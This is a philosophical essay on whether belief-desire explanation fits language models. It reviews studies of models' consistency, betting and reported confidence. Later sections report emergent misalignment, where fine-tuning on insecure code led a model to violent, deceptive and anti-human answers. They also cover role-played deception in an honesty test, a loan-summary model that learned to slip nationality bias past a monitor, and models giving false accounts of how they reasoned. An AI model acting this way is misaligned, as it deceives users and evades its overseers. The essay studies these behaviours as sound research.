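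On some theories, language agents may not have beliefs or desires. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, so on his view an agent without consciousness is at best a borderline believer. Some philosophers define desire as a disposition to feel pleasure. Others say that a belief is whatever plays the role that a finished science of the *human* mind assigns to beliefs, and the inner workings of a language agent may be too different from ours to qualify.

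The argument from Fodor's conditions seems too quick. The sentences in the file do nothing until a language model reads them, and the model contributes much that isn't in the file. When the agent invites people to a party, it relies on the fact that a party needs guests, which presumably nobody wrote down. Similarly, a woman who consults her diary every morning needs beliefs that aren't in the diary to understand it. So even if the written sentences are beliefs, they can't be all of the agent's beliefs, and it still isn't clear whether the language model has any.

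### Good evidence of representation, mixed evidence of action

Goldstein and Levinstein split this question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Philosophers have proposed that a representation must carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. The probes and edits of Othello-GPT's representation of the board bear on the first two.

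Some of their other evidence comes from models that deal with much more than a board game. Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it selected a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. They also found that the same internal features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, examples that matched shades of red with numerical colour codes, and it could then work out the codes for blues. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was given the sequence so far, which looks a lot like a set of credences.

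However, some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly with thousands of special-purpose rules. Models that give good directions around a city can have an incoherent map of it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be very complicated and depend heavily on context.

They are less sure about action. They don't think it matters that a model mostly produces text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. Models that write software now break a large task into parts, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say such a model believes the test failed and wants the program to work. But the user sets the goal, and each session may begin with no memory of the last. Raphaël Millière has also argued that the training that makes models helpful gives them only shallow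 tendencies, which a change of prompt can disrupt.

The first two of these points don't seem very damaging. Employees often work towards goals that somebody else chose. A person with amnesia has beliefs while she is talking to you, and the Smallville agents keep their memories anyway. Millière's point is more serious, and it is close to an objection that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others. A model may behave very differently if someone rewords a question slightly. Suppose it recommends an umbrella when asked "Should I take one?" but advises against it when asked "Is it worth carrying one?" It would then be hard to say what it believes about the rain.

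Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, though it is then unclear which entity that agent is. Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply must predict which answers will please whom, because almost any answer can be explained afterwards as an attempt to please. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable the answers are, and regard the question of whether models have beliefs and desires as open.

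### Working out attitudes from the computation

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we knew everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how we could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a human being, but engineers know nearly everything about an artificial network, including its weights, activations and training history. Chalmers proposes to work out a system's propositional attitudes from these computational facts, together with any relevant facts about its surroundings.

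He calls the long-term aim "thought logging". For a chess program, part of the log might record the goal of winning the game, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win it, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible if a system has infinitely many attitudes, so he would settle for the active or important ones. A list of active *concepts* wouldn't be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

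Existing methods mostly produce lists of concepts. In 2024, researchers analysed Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that re-described the model's activations using 34 million units, only around a hundred of which were active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. This shows which concept is active in the model, but not what the model takes to be true of the bridge. The reasoning that a model writes out before answering is in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, but it leaves things out and can give the wrong reasons for an answer.

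Chalmers talks about "generalized" propositional attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. This is his answer to the objection, which many people will raise, that a machine has no mind and so can't have beliefs. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He also counts map-like representations that don't have the structure of a sentence.

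This is a sensible policy for engineers, who need to know what a system is aiming at whether or not it is conscious. But a thermostat also has attitudes by this standard, so showing that a language model has them establishes little. It matters more which attitudes the model has and how much of its behaviour they explain. Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better. He thinks it is still worth describing models in terms of attitudes, because people can understand these descriptions and because they supply reasons and generalisations that a description of the algorithm doesn't.

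### The argument that the words are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that language models lack even the modest attitudes needed to mean anything by their words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she has said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, rather than her listeners' interpretation. She doesn't need to think about her intention. It is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, explains why she said the word.

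Their argument is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models have none. It is the second premise that bears on folk psychology. They give several reasons for it:

- Software splits text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, not what they mean, and "bat" gets the same code in both senses.
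- The same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and it has no way of telling that its data are language.
- Engineers train the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.
- There is some randomness in how it picks each token, and it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

On their view, readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence.

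The point about "bat" is true of the code that goes into the network. But as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates a token's representation using the tokens before it. By the middle of the network, "bat" can have one representation after "cricket" and another after "vampire". Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether these function as two concepts. The point about proteins seems to prove too much, because the cells in Sita's brain also receive only electrical and chemical signals, which aren't marked as language. A system trained only to predict tokens may still represent other things if that helps it predict, as Othello-GPT represents the board.

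Some philosophers reject the first premise instead. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she is talking about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model trained on those people's writing may refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she had given the name to her pet aardvark, she would be talking about the aardvark. That seems right, but it leads back to the second premise, because the dispute is now about whether a model has any state that plays the role of Lucy's intention.

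Settling both premises about meaning might not settle whether a model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences phonetically has beliefs whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them. The sceptics' objection that models answer inconsistently is easier to test, because researchers can ask a model the same question in many ways and check whether its answers are consistent.

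### One belief, sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a profile of a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from games of Werewolf, in which most of the players try to identify the hidden werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. Each of the rest described two versions of a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether the average response would be higher in the first.

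Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it had to estimate how likely the unknown was, as a number, on a five-point scale, or by choosing between five ranges. In one, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also required a decision, but four included a probability threshold for acting, four included a bet, and four included how bad one possible mistake was compared with the other. Smolin and Wilder chose the numbers so that the three framings had matching probability thresholds. A bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking if the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), and the same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is *r* times as bad as screening a healthy one.

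Suppose an agent's degree of belief that the patient is ill is 0.25. The average result of the bet is then 0.25 × *r* − 0.75:

| Points won if the patient is ill | Matching threshold | Average result of the bet | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.25 | No |
| 4 | 20% | +0.25 | Yes |
| 9 | 10% | +1.50 | Yes |
| 19 | 5% | +4.00 | Yes |

Comparing average harms gives the same answers. If a missed illness is twice as bad as a needless test, the average harm is 0.5 without screening and 0.75 with it, so the agent shouldn't screen. If a missed illness is four times as bad, the average harm without screening rises to 1, so the agent should screen. A single degree of belief therefore determines all twelve answers, and an observer can also use the answers to infer the belief. An agent that acts when the threshold is 20% but not when it is 33.3% must have a degree of belief between the two,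 which is enough to predict how it will bet.

Real models aren't this consistent, so Smolin and Wilder treated the degree of belief, *z*, as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They assumed that the probabilities a model reports are scattered around *z*. For the decisions, they used

logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

They estimated α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief could only make a model more likely to act. Without some such restriction, the exercise would show nothing, because a flexible enough formula could fit any behaviour.

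In a second version, all twelve prompts share the same α and β, and the formula includes the threshold τ that the prompt states or implies:

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)].

Here β measures how sharply the agent's decisions depend on its belief. If the earlier agent with a belief of 0.25 has an α of 0 and a β of 1, it acts 57% of the time at the 20% threshold and 40% at the 33.3% threshold, so its decisions barely reflect its belief. If β is 5, the figures are 81% and 12%.

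### How well the predictions did

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions to predict the answers. They measured success mainly by concordance. When a model screened one patient and not another, the prediction is concordant if it gave the first patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

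The more capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the inferred belief accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden quantities instead of one, or more flexible curves, made no detectable difference.

The second formula allowed a harder test. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the three framings, two of the three domains, or both, and then predicted the results they had left out. For the best models, the rankings were still nearly perfect, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. So an observer who had never seen such a model bet, or answer questions about Werewolf, could use its other answers about a player to predict fairly well which bets on that player it would accept. The weaker models were much less predictable.

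For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power (above chance) of all the other answers together, so an observer hardly needs the other answers. These models are good at reporting how likely they take something to be, though this is easier than reporting the reasons for a choice, which the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study did poorly.

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the decisions contained information about the truth that was missing from the inferred belief. If a model had information about who the werewolf was and used it when voting but not when reporting probabilities, its votes would be more accurate than its inferred belief could explain. The capable models' decisions contained very little such information.

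### Weak models and odd bets

The formulas also give the probability at which a model is as likely to act as not. This threshold should be 20% if the prompt says to act at 20% and the model follows the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated threshold. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds depended on the framing. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. For example, such a model might screen a patient when told to do so at 20%, but decline a bet at matching odds that the same patient is ill.

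Smolin and Wilder think it is often better to say that the model has a belief about the patient but doesn't hold it as a probability than to say it has no belief, because its answers within each framing still tend to rise and fall with the same hidden quantity. People are also influenced by how a choice is presented, and nobody takes this to show that they have no beliefs. A dislike of risk might also explain the reluctance to bet. But for the weakest models, the connection between the inferred belief and the decisions was noisy, so calling it a belief doesn't help much with prediction.

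### What the test leaves out

Each question had two possible answers and called for a single decision. Smolin and Wilder say that longer tasks still need testing. The prompts also supplied most of the goals, as thresholds, costs and payoffs. The results therefore show that capable models act on their estimates as instructed, but provide little evidence about whether the models have desires of their own.

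Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering. A model that has to act at 20% can write down an estimate, compare it with 20% and act accordingly, so it isn't surprising that its decision fits its belief. It is more impressive that its estimates agreed across sixteen prompts. But a simple spreadsheet that estimated the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared it with the threshold would also be perfectly consistent. Garg's idea of a floor would be useful here, because the high scores would be less impressive if someone could predict a model's decisions just as well from the patient's age and medical history, without inferring any belief.

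(There is a smaller problem with the weaker models. Smolin and Wilder used only cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which meant 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Seven of the nine models kept more than 95% in every domain.)

### The results on each view

The levels view gains the most support, at least in Dennett's version, because Smolin and Wilder tested something very close to his predictive definition of belief. They don't claim to have shown that his account is correct, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The spreadsheet is a problem for Dennett too, though he can say that it has only a very limited sort of belief, like a thermostat's. If a doctor adds that the patient's records were mixed up with another patient's, the spreadsheet can't use that information. A language model might, and a fuller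 test would check whether all sixteen of its answers changed to match. Egan would also want to know whether some inner state caused the changes.

The results are compatible with the identity view but give it little direct support. A single number would predict a model's answers if one inner state represented the patient's risk and drove them all. But it would also predict them if the model estimated the risk in a different way for each prompt and reached similar estimates. To test which explanation is right, researchers could look for activations that track the inferred belief and then alter them. If the reported probability, the bets and the screening decisions all shifted together, that would be good evidence of a single state. It still wouldn't be evidence of an inner sentence, and work by Shai and colleagues suggests that the state might be more like a position in a space of probabilities.

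Smolin and Wilder's statistical model still relies on belief, although a defender of the replacement view could say that it replaces belief with something more precise, a number. As with McKay's model of delusion, a degree of belief that a patient is ill is still a propositional attitude, and the formula that links it to action is similar to the belief-desire principle but uses numbers. The trend is also a problem for the replacement view. If belief were a crude approximation that worked only for simple systems, it should become less useful as models become more capable, but in these tests it became more useful.

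The same trend bears on the normal-cases argument. Language models are very unusual agents by everyday standards, yet the most capable ones were the easiest to predict from their beliefs. This fits Dennett's idea that our predictions rely on an agent being rational better than it fits Stich's idea that they rely on the agent being like us. The evidence doesn't settle which is right, because language models learn from human writing and may resemble us more than their machinery suggests.

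## Where belief-desire explanation of language models breaks down

The best models Smolin and Wilder tested were easy to predict from their beliefs when each question called for one estimate and one decision. In other experiments, people who treat a language model as a person with settled beliefs and aims predict its behavior wrongly. The normal-cases argument leads us to expect such failures with an agent so unlike us. It also implies that a computational explanation will do better, but this has to be checked case by case because nobody yet has a computational explanation for some of these failures.

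### Insecure code and dinner with Hitler

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Betley was working on something else when he asked the model about its alignment, and it claimed to be misaligned. It also gave violent recommendations, deceptive advice and anti-human opinions in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin say the model gave such answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, though the team's first report gave a rate of about 20% for GPT-4o. Models fine-tuned on secure code never gave such answers.

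The natural explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is that the model has learned that its users want insecure code. This predicts that it will write insecure code and answer everything else normally. A programmer whose boss makes him write careless code for a month may pick up bad habits, but he doesn't start to admire dictators, so anyone who thought of the model as a colleague would have been surprised by its answers.

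In hindsight, a better attribution is that the model now behaves like a malicious character. This fits another of Betley's experiments, in which the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. Training on those examples didn't have the broad effect. The effect seems to depend on whether only a malicious or careless assistant would have supplied the code.

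The computational explanation relies on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Researchers can find one by prompting a model to show a trait, then prompting it to suppress the trait, and comparing the activations. Several teams found that emergently misaligned models had shifted along such a direction. Adding activity along it made a normal model misbehave, and subtracting activity reduced the misbehaviour.

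Beckmann and Butlin explain how training on code could have this effect. Some kinds of fine-tuning can add the same vector, *b*, to the model's activations whatever the input. Let *v* be the "evil" direction. If

*b* = α*v*,

then fine-tuning does just what a researcher does when she turns up the trait by α in every conversation. This one change makes insecure code more likely in all 6,000 examples. To learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave well, the model would also have to learn when *not* to apply the change. Edward Turner and colleagues found that training reduces error faster by shifting the persona than by learning the narrow behaviour.

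This explanation is better than talk of a malicious character for identifying what will cause the problem and what will cure it. It accounts for the finding that models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on advice about extreme sports shift in very similar directions. But it came after the discovery, so neither kind of explanation predicted the problem. Thinking in terms of a character also still makes the model's answers easier to predict. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and its later answers included inviting Hitler to dinner. Nobody could have predicted that answer from a vector without first knowing that the vector stood for something like evil.

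### Lies, roles and reflexes

Deception is a harder case, because whether a model is deceiving anyone depends on what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, looked for examples of deliberate deception clear enough to test a lie detector on, and concluded that researchers don't yet have them.

One of Smith and colleagues' cases comes from MASK, a test of honesty. The instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and that nobody else knows about an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But between its lines of dialogue, Gemini also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues asked several models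 whether they would expect such instructions in real use. The larger and newer models rated most of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who had probably written the scenarios, Gemini often said an AI safety researcher. When the user said it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the character.

Someone who thinks Gemini wants to fool the President will correctly predict the lie but be puzzled by the stage directions. If they think instead that it wants to write the scene the user seems to be asking for, they can predict both. Both explanations attribute beliefs and desires, and people often use the second kind for actors. So the case shows only that the first attribution to come to mind was wrong, not that folk psychology fails.

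Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used tricks like those used to get around a model's safety training. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They infer that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what it believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

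A man whose employer gives him a badge with someone else's name on it doesn't come to believe he is that person, because he has memories and can look in a mirror. When an instruction tells Gemini that it is a different model, little else in the conversation indicates which model it is, so believing the instruction may be reasonable. We are misled because we expect a belief about one's own identity to be hard to change.

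A computational test might help here. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models playing historical figures kept most of their internal representations of what is true, whereas emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. If a probe classified "I am Qwen" as true after the plain instruction and false after the instruction to pretend, that would support Smith and colleagues' reading. But researchers would first have to check the probe on examples where they already know what the model believes, and they lack such examples.

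It can also be unclear whether a behaviour is a strategy or a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may want to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. A person who did this would know what he was hiding, but Smith and colleagues expect that the model had only a reflex to be harsher about some applicants. They say it would take an investigation to find out.

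They also give a general reason why it is so hard to attribute beliefs to a model. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We often know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model, so we have to infer both from what it does. In conversation, it only produces text. Researchers can easily find two statements that contradict each other, but they can't check either one against any other kind of behavior.

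### Saying one thing and betting another

One way round the last problem is to give the model a decision to make. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's odds and told them to bet up to $100 in line with their beliefs. In every version of the test, each model took the side its stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models took the opposite side more often than not.

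Some of this could be a familiar human mistake. Suppose a bettor is 80% sure that something will happen, and the market price implies a 90% chance. A dollar on "yes" returns 0.8/0.9, or about 89 cents on average, and a dollar on "no" returns 0.2/0.1, or $2. She should bet on "no", but many people would bet on "yes" because they expect it to happen. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on the toss of a fair coin, but that test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a fair coin has no likelier side. The mistake probably doesn't explain everything, since their other tests also found mismatches. Models that had a perfectly reliable search tool often didn't use it when their confidence in their own answer was near zero. They also gave up some confident answers as soon as a user objected, and defended doubtful ones.

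Pal and colleagues don't offer a mechanism, so there is no computational explanation to compare with the one in terms of beliefs. But they did find a better predictor of a model's bets than its stated confidence. Each model bet under two rules for valuing its winnings, and the sides it took under one rule had a correlation of about 90% with the sides it took under the other. An observer would have done better to rely on how the model had bet before than on what it said, much as the attendant in Dennett's asylum relied on patterns in his patient's responses. The models may still have had fairly stable beliefs that their reports misstated. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, similarly argues that the confidence a model reports has more to do with its commitment to an answer than with how likely the answer is to be right.

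Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that requires no assumption about what the model wants. They gave four models the same 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, such as judging from a heart tracing whether a patient had structural heart disease. Each model reported the probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out, or declined to decide. If the reported probability sums up everything the model has inferred about the patient, then also learning the decision shouldn't help someone who knows that probability predict the true diagnosis.

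In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the decision carried information about the diagnosis beyond the reported probability. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. So the reported probabilities seem to leave out a little of the information reflected in the models' decisions, and very little for the stronger models. The models' choices also mostly shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose, with the clear exception of Llama on the task about feverish children.

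Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the best current ones, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest results come from newer models. The gap between models' words and actions may therefore be closing, but it isn't safe to assume so, because the two studies used different tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes acted less consistently than much weaker models in Pal and colleagues' study. They also found hardly any link between how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how consistently it acted on that confidence.

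### Carrying the one

Models can also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the total as somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

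A schoolchild who gave that explanation would probably be right about how she added. The model seems to have learned to add because it helped with prediction, and to have learned how people *explain* addition by reading their explanations, with nothing to make the two agree. Its account resembles the reasons shoppers gave in the stocking study, which were also plausible to anyone who didn't know the real cause.

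Both accounts predict the right answer, so their predictions would differ only when the model makes a mistake. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, which is too low, while a poor estimate combined with a correct last digit could give 85 or 105. Once researchers have traced the two processes, they can also disturb one and check whether the answer changes as expected. They can't get such an experiment from the model's own explanation, because it describes steps that didn't occur.

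Chalmers cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues showing that models can give wrong reasons for their answers when they reason in writing. In one experiment, the correct answer to every sample question was option A. This pattern made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations didn't mention it. Folk psychology goes wrong here because it involves trusting the model's testimony. The belief-desire principle isn't at fault, since it doesn't imply that agents know how their own minds work.

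### The weights, the conversation and the character

All these cases raise the question of what has the belief. When Gemini says in one conversation that it is Gemini and in another that it is Qwen, it looks inconsistent only if both statements come from the same believer. This question hardly arises with people, because each body normally has one set of memories and one character. But a language model's weights may be used in thousands of conversations at once.

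In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to set aside whether models really have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour fits the interpretation that it believes something. He favours attributing quasi-beliefs to the *thread*, a virtual entity that lasts as long as the conversation and its memory, and argues against attributing them to the abstract model or the hardware. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, but what the user is talking to takes in new information. The hardware can change, since a conversation may be processed first in New York and then in Texas, on machines that are handling other people's conversations at the same time.

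Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, which is one model running on one conversation. This differs from the thread when a service switches models partway through a conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores vectors for each token, and later tokens draw on them. These vectors can hold information that the text doesn't, such as Claude's advance choice of "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". A second model that took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", would have to reread the text and build its own vectors, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the plan belonged to the first model's share of the conversation and was lost in the switch. This is a good argument if beliefs and intentions are inner states, but if they are patterns in behaviour, as Dennett thinks, the thread remains a reasonable choice as long as the replies are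 consistent with one another.

The third candidate is the persona. Christina Lu and colleagues held a conversation that gradually encouraged a model, Qwen 3 32B, to attend to its own experience, until it described itself as conscious. During the conversation, its activations moved steadily away from the region typical of a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin then shifted the vectors the model had stored for its own earlier replies back towards the assistant, without changing the text. They asked each version ten times who it was. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. This was a small experiment on one model, but it indicates that the model's descriptions of itself depend partly on an internal record of the character it has been playing.

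Some apparent beliefs and desires change with the persona. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, a single direction in the activations represented how much the model liked a task. In the usual assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a fraudulent e-mail, but in an evil persona it became strongly active for the e-mail. Another study found that a direction for truth also depended on the persona. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the view that a conversation in which the persona changes contains two minds, one after the other. They admit that the second persona can draw on everything the first one thought, which is a serious objection to this view. Phineas Gage likewise kept his memories when his character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, and most people think he was the same man.

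Smolin and Wilder made part of this question measurable. They gave a model a case, such as a game of Werewolf, and had it reason about the case several times without settling on a probability. They then had it estimate the probability several times from each piece of reasoning. If the belief were stored entirely in the weights, estimates made after the same reasoning would be no more alike than estimates made after different reasoning.

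They compared the two using the share of the variation in estimates that comes from differences between pieces of reasoning. Suppose one piece leads to estimates of 10% and 30%, and another to estimates of 30% and 50%. The averages for the two pieces, 20% and 40%, are each 10 points from the overall average of 30%, so the variance between the pieces is 10² = 100. Each estimate is also 10 points from the average for its own piece, so the variance within the pieces is 100 too, and the share is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The share they measured was also typically about 0.5, across 30 cases in each of their three domains. They tested only two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and the fairly small Gemma 3 12B.

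About half of the variation in a model's answers about a single case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. The weights matter too, since estimates from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well than estimates from the same line.

This result may explain part of what Yamin and colleagues found. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model may have reasoned differently each time. Its decision could then add information to the probability it gave, as a second doctor's opinion adds to the first, even if the model withheld nothing.

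Whether a belief belongs to the model's weights, a single conversation or a persona probably depends on the belief. The weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and nearly every conversation will draw on it. An opinion about whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf may belong to one conversation, and the attraction of writing a fraudulent e-mail may belong to one persona. Someone who says "the model believes" in all three cases will sometimes wrongly expect different conversations to agree.

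### Whether to change the vocabulary

Some researchers think the trouble starts with words like "believes". Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common such language is in 158,847 abstracts of computer science papers. They counted an abstract if a language model judged that "he" or "she" would suit at least one sentence about a system better than "it". The proportion rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models.

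Ibrahim and Cheng are mainly concerned that the assumptions behind describing models in human terms limit what researchers try. For example, a researcher who sees a model's flattery of users as a character flaw may tell the model to be more independent instead of looking at the features of language that produce the flattery. Similarly, researchers who assume that reasoning has to be in words may neglect methods that let a model reason in its internal activations. Ibrahim and Cheng would rather describe apparent deception as role-play, which directs attention to the training data and to how later training changed the model. They don't want to abolish human comparisons, and they accept that these led to useful methods, such as getting models to reason step by step.

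This is sensible advice about where to look for causes, but role-play is itself an idea from folk psychology, as they acknowledge. In the cases above, researchers used the idea of a character to reach the best available explanation of emergent misalignment, and the idea of an actor explained Gemini's answer to the President.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They compare people who sense a mind behind fluent text to people who see faces in clouds, and point out that describing a system in terms of beliefs is no evidence that it has any. That is true, but it is no objection to using the description to make a prediction and then checking it.

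Chalmers replies to such critics that "belief" and "desire" may well be crude terms for AI systems, but that it is hard to explain what these systems do without something like the notions of a goal and a model of the world. He expects that many generalisations of human psychology won't apply to them, but that the belief-desire principle still should, because it is plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

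The evidence in this section mostly fits that reply. Several further expectations failed: that a bad habit in one kind of work won't change someone's whole character, that people know who they are, that they bet in line with what they say, and that they can tell us how they did a sum. These belong to what Morton calls the how-to manual, which people compiled from experience of other people, and the idea of a belief doesn't require them. Pal and colleagues' betting results come closest to showing that the principle itself fails, but they might show only that the models' reports are inaccurate.

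So an investigator should first try revising the belief or desire she has attributed to the model. She should ask whether the model is playing a part, whether the two answers came from the same conversation, and whether its actions suggest a different belief from the one it reports. She should switch to computational terms when each new result requires another special belief or desire to explain it, or when the question is about something that beliefs and desires don't explain even in people, such as how a model adds or why a month of bad code should alter its opinions.

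To justify the change, the new description has to predict unseen results better than the best belief-desire attribution that someone with the same information could make. It should also tell her what to alter. The persona vector passes the second test, because subtracting it reduces the misbehaviour. For the loan model, nobody has yet reported the experiment that would decide between strategy and reflex. Researchers could tell the model, credibly, that the monitor is off. If it was hiding its reasons, it should start to mention nationality when that would help it get the decision it wants. If it goes on writing harsher summaries without mentioning nationality, "reflex" is the better word, as "habit" is for an overtrained rat's lever-pressing.
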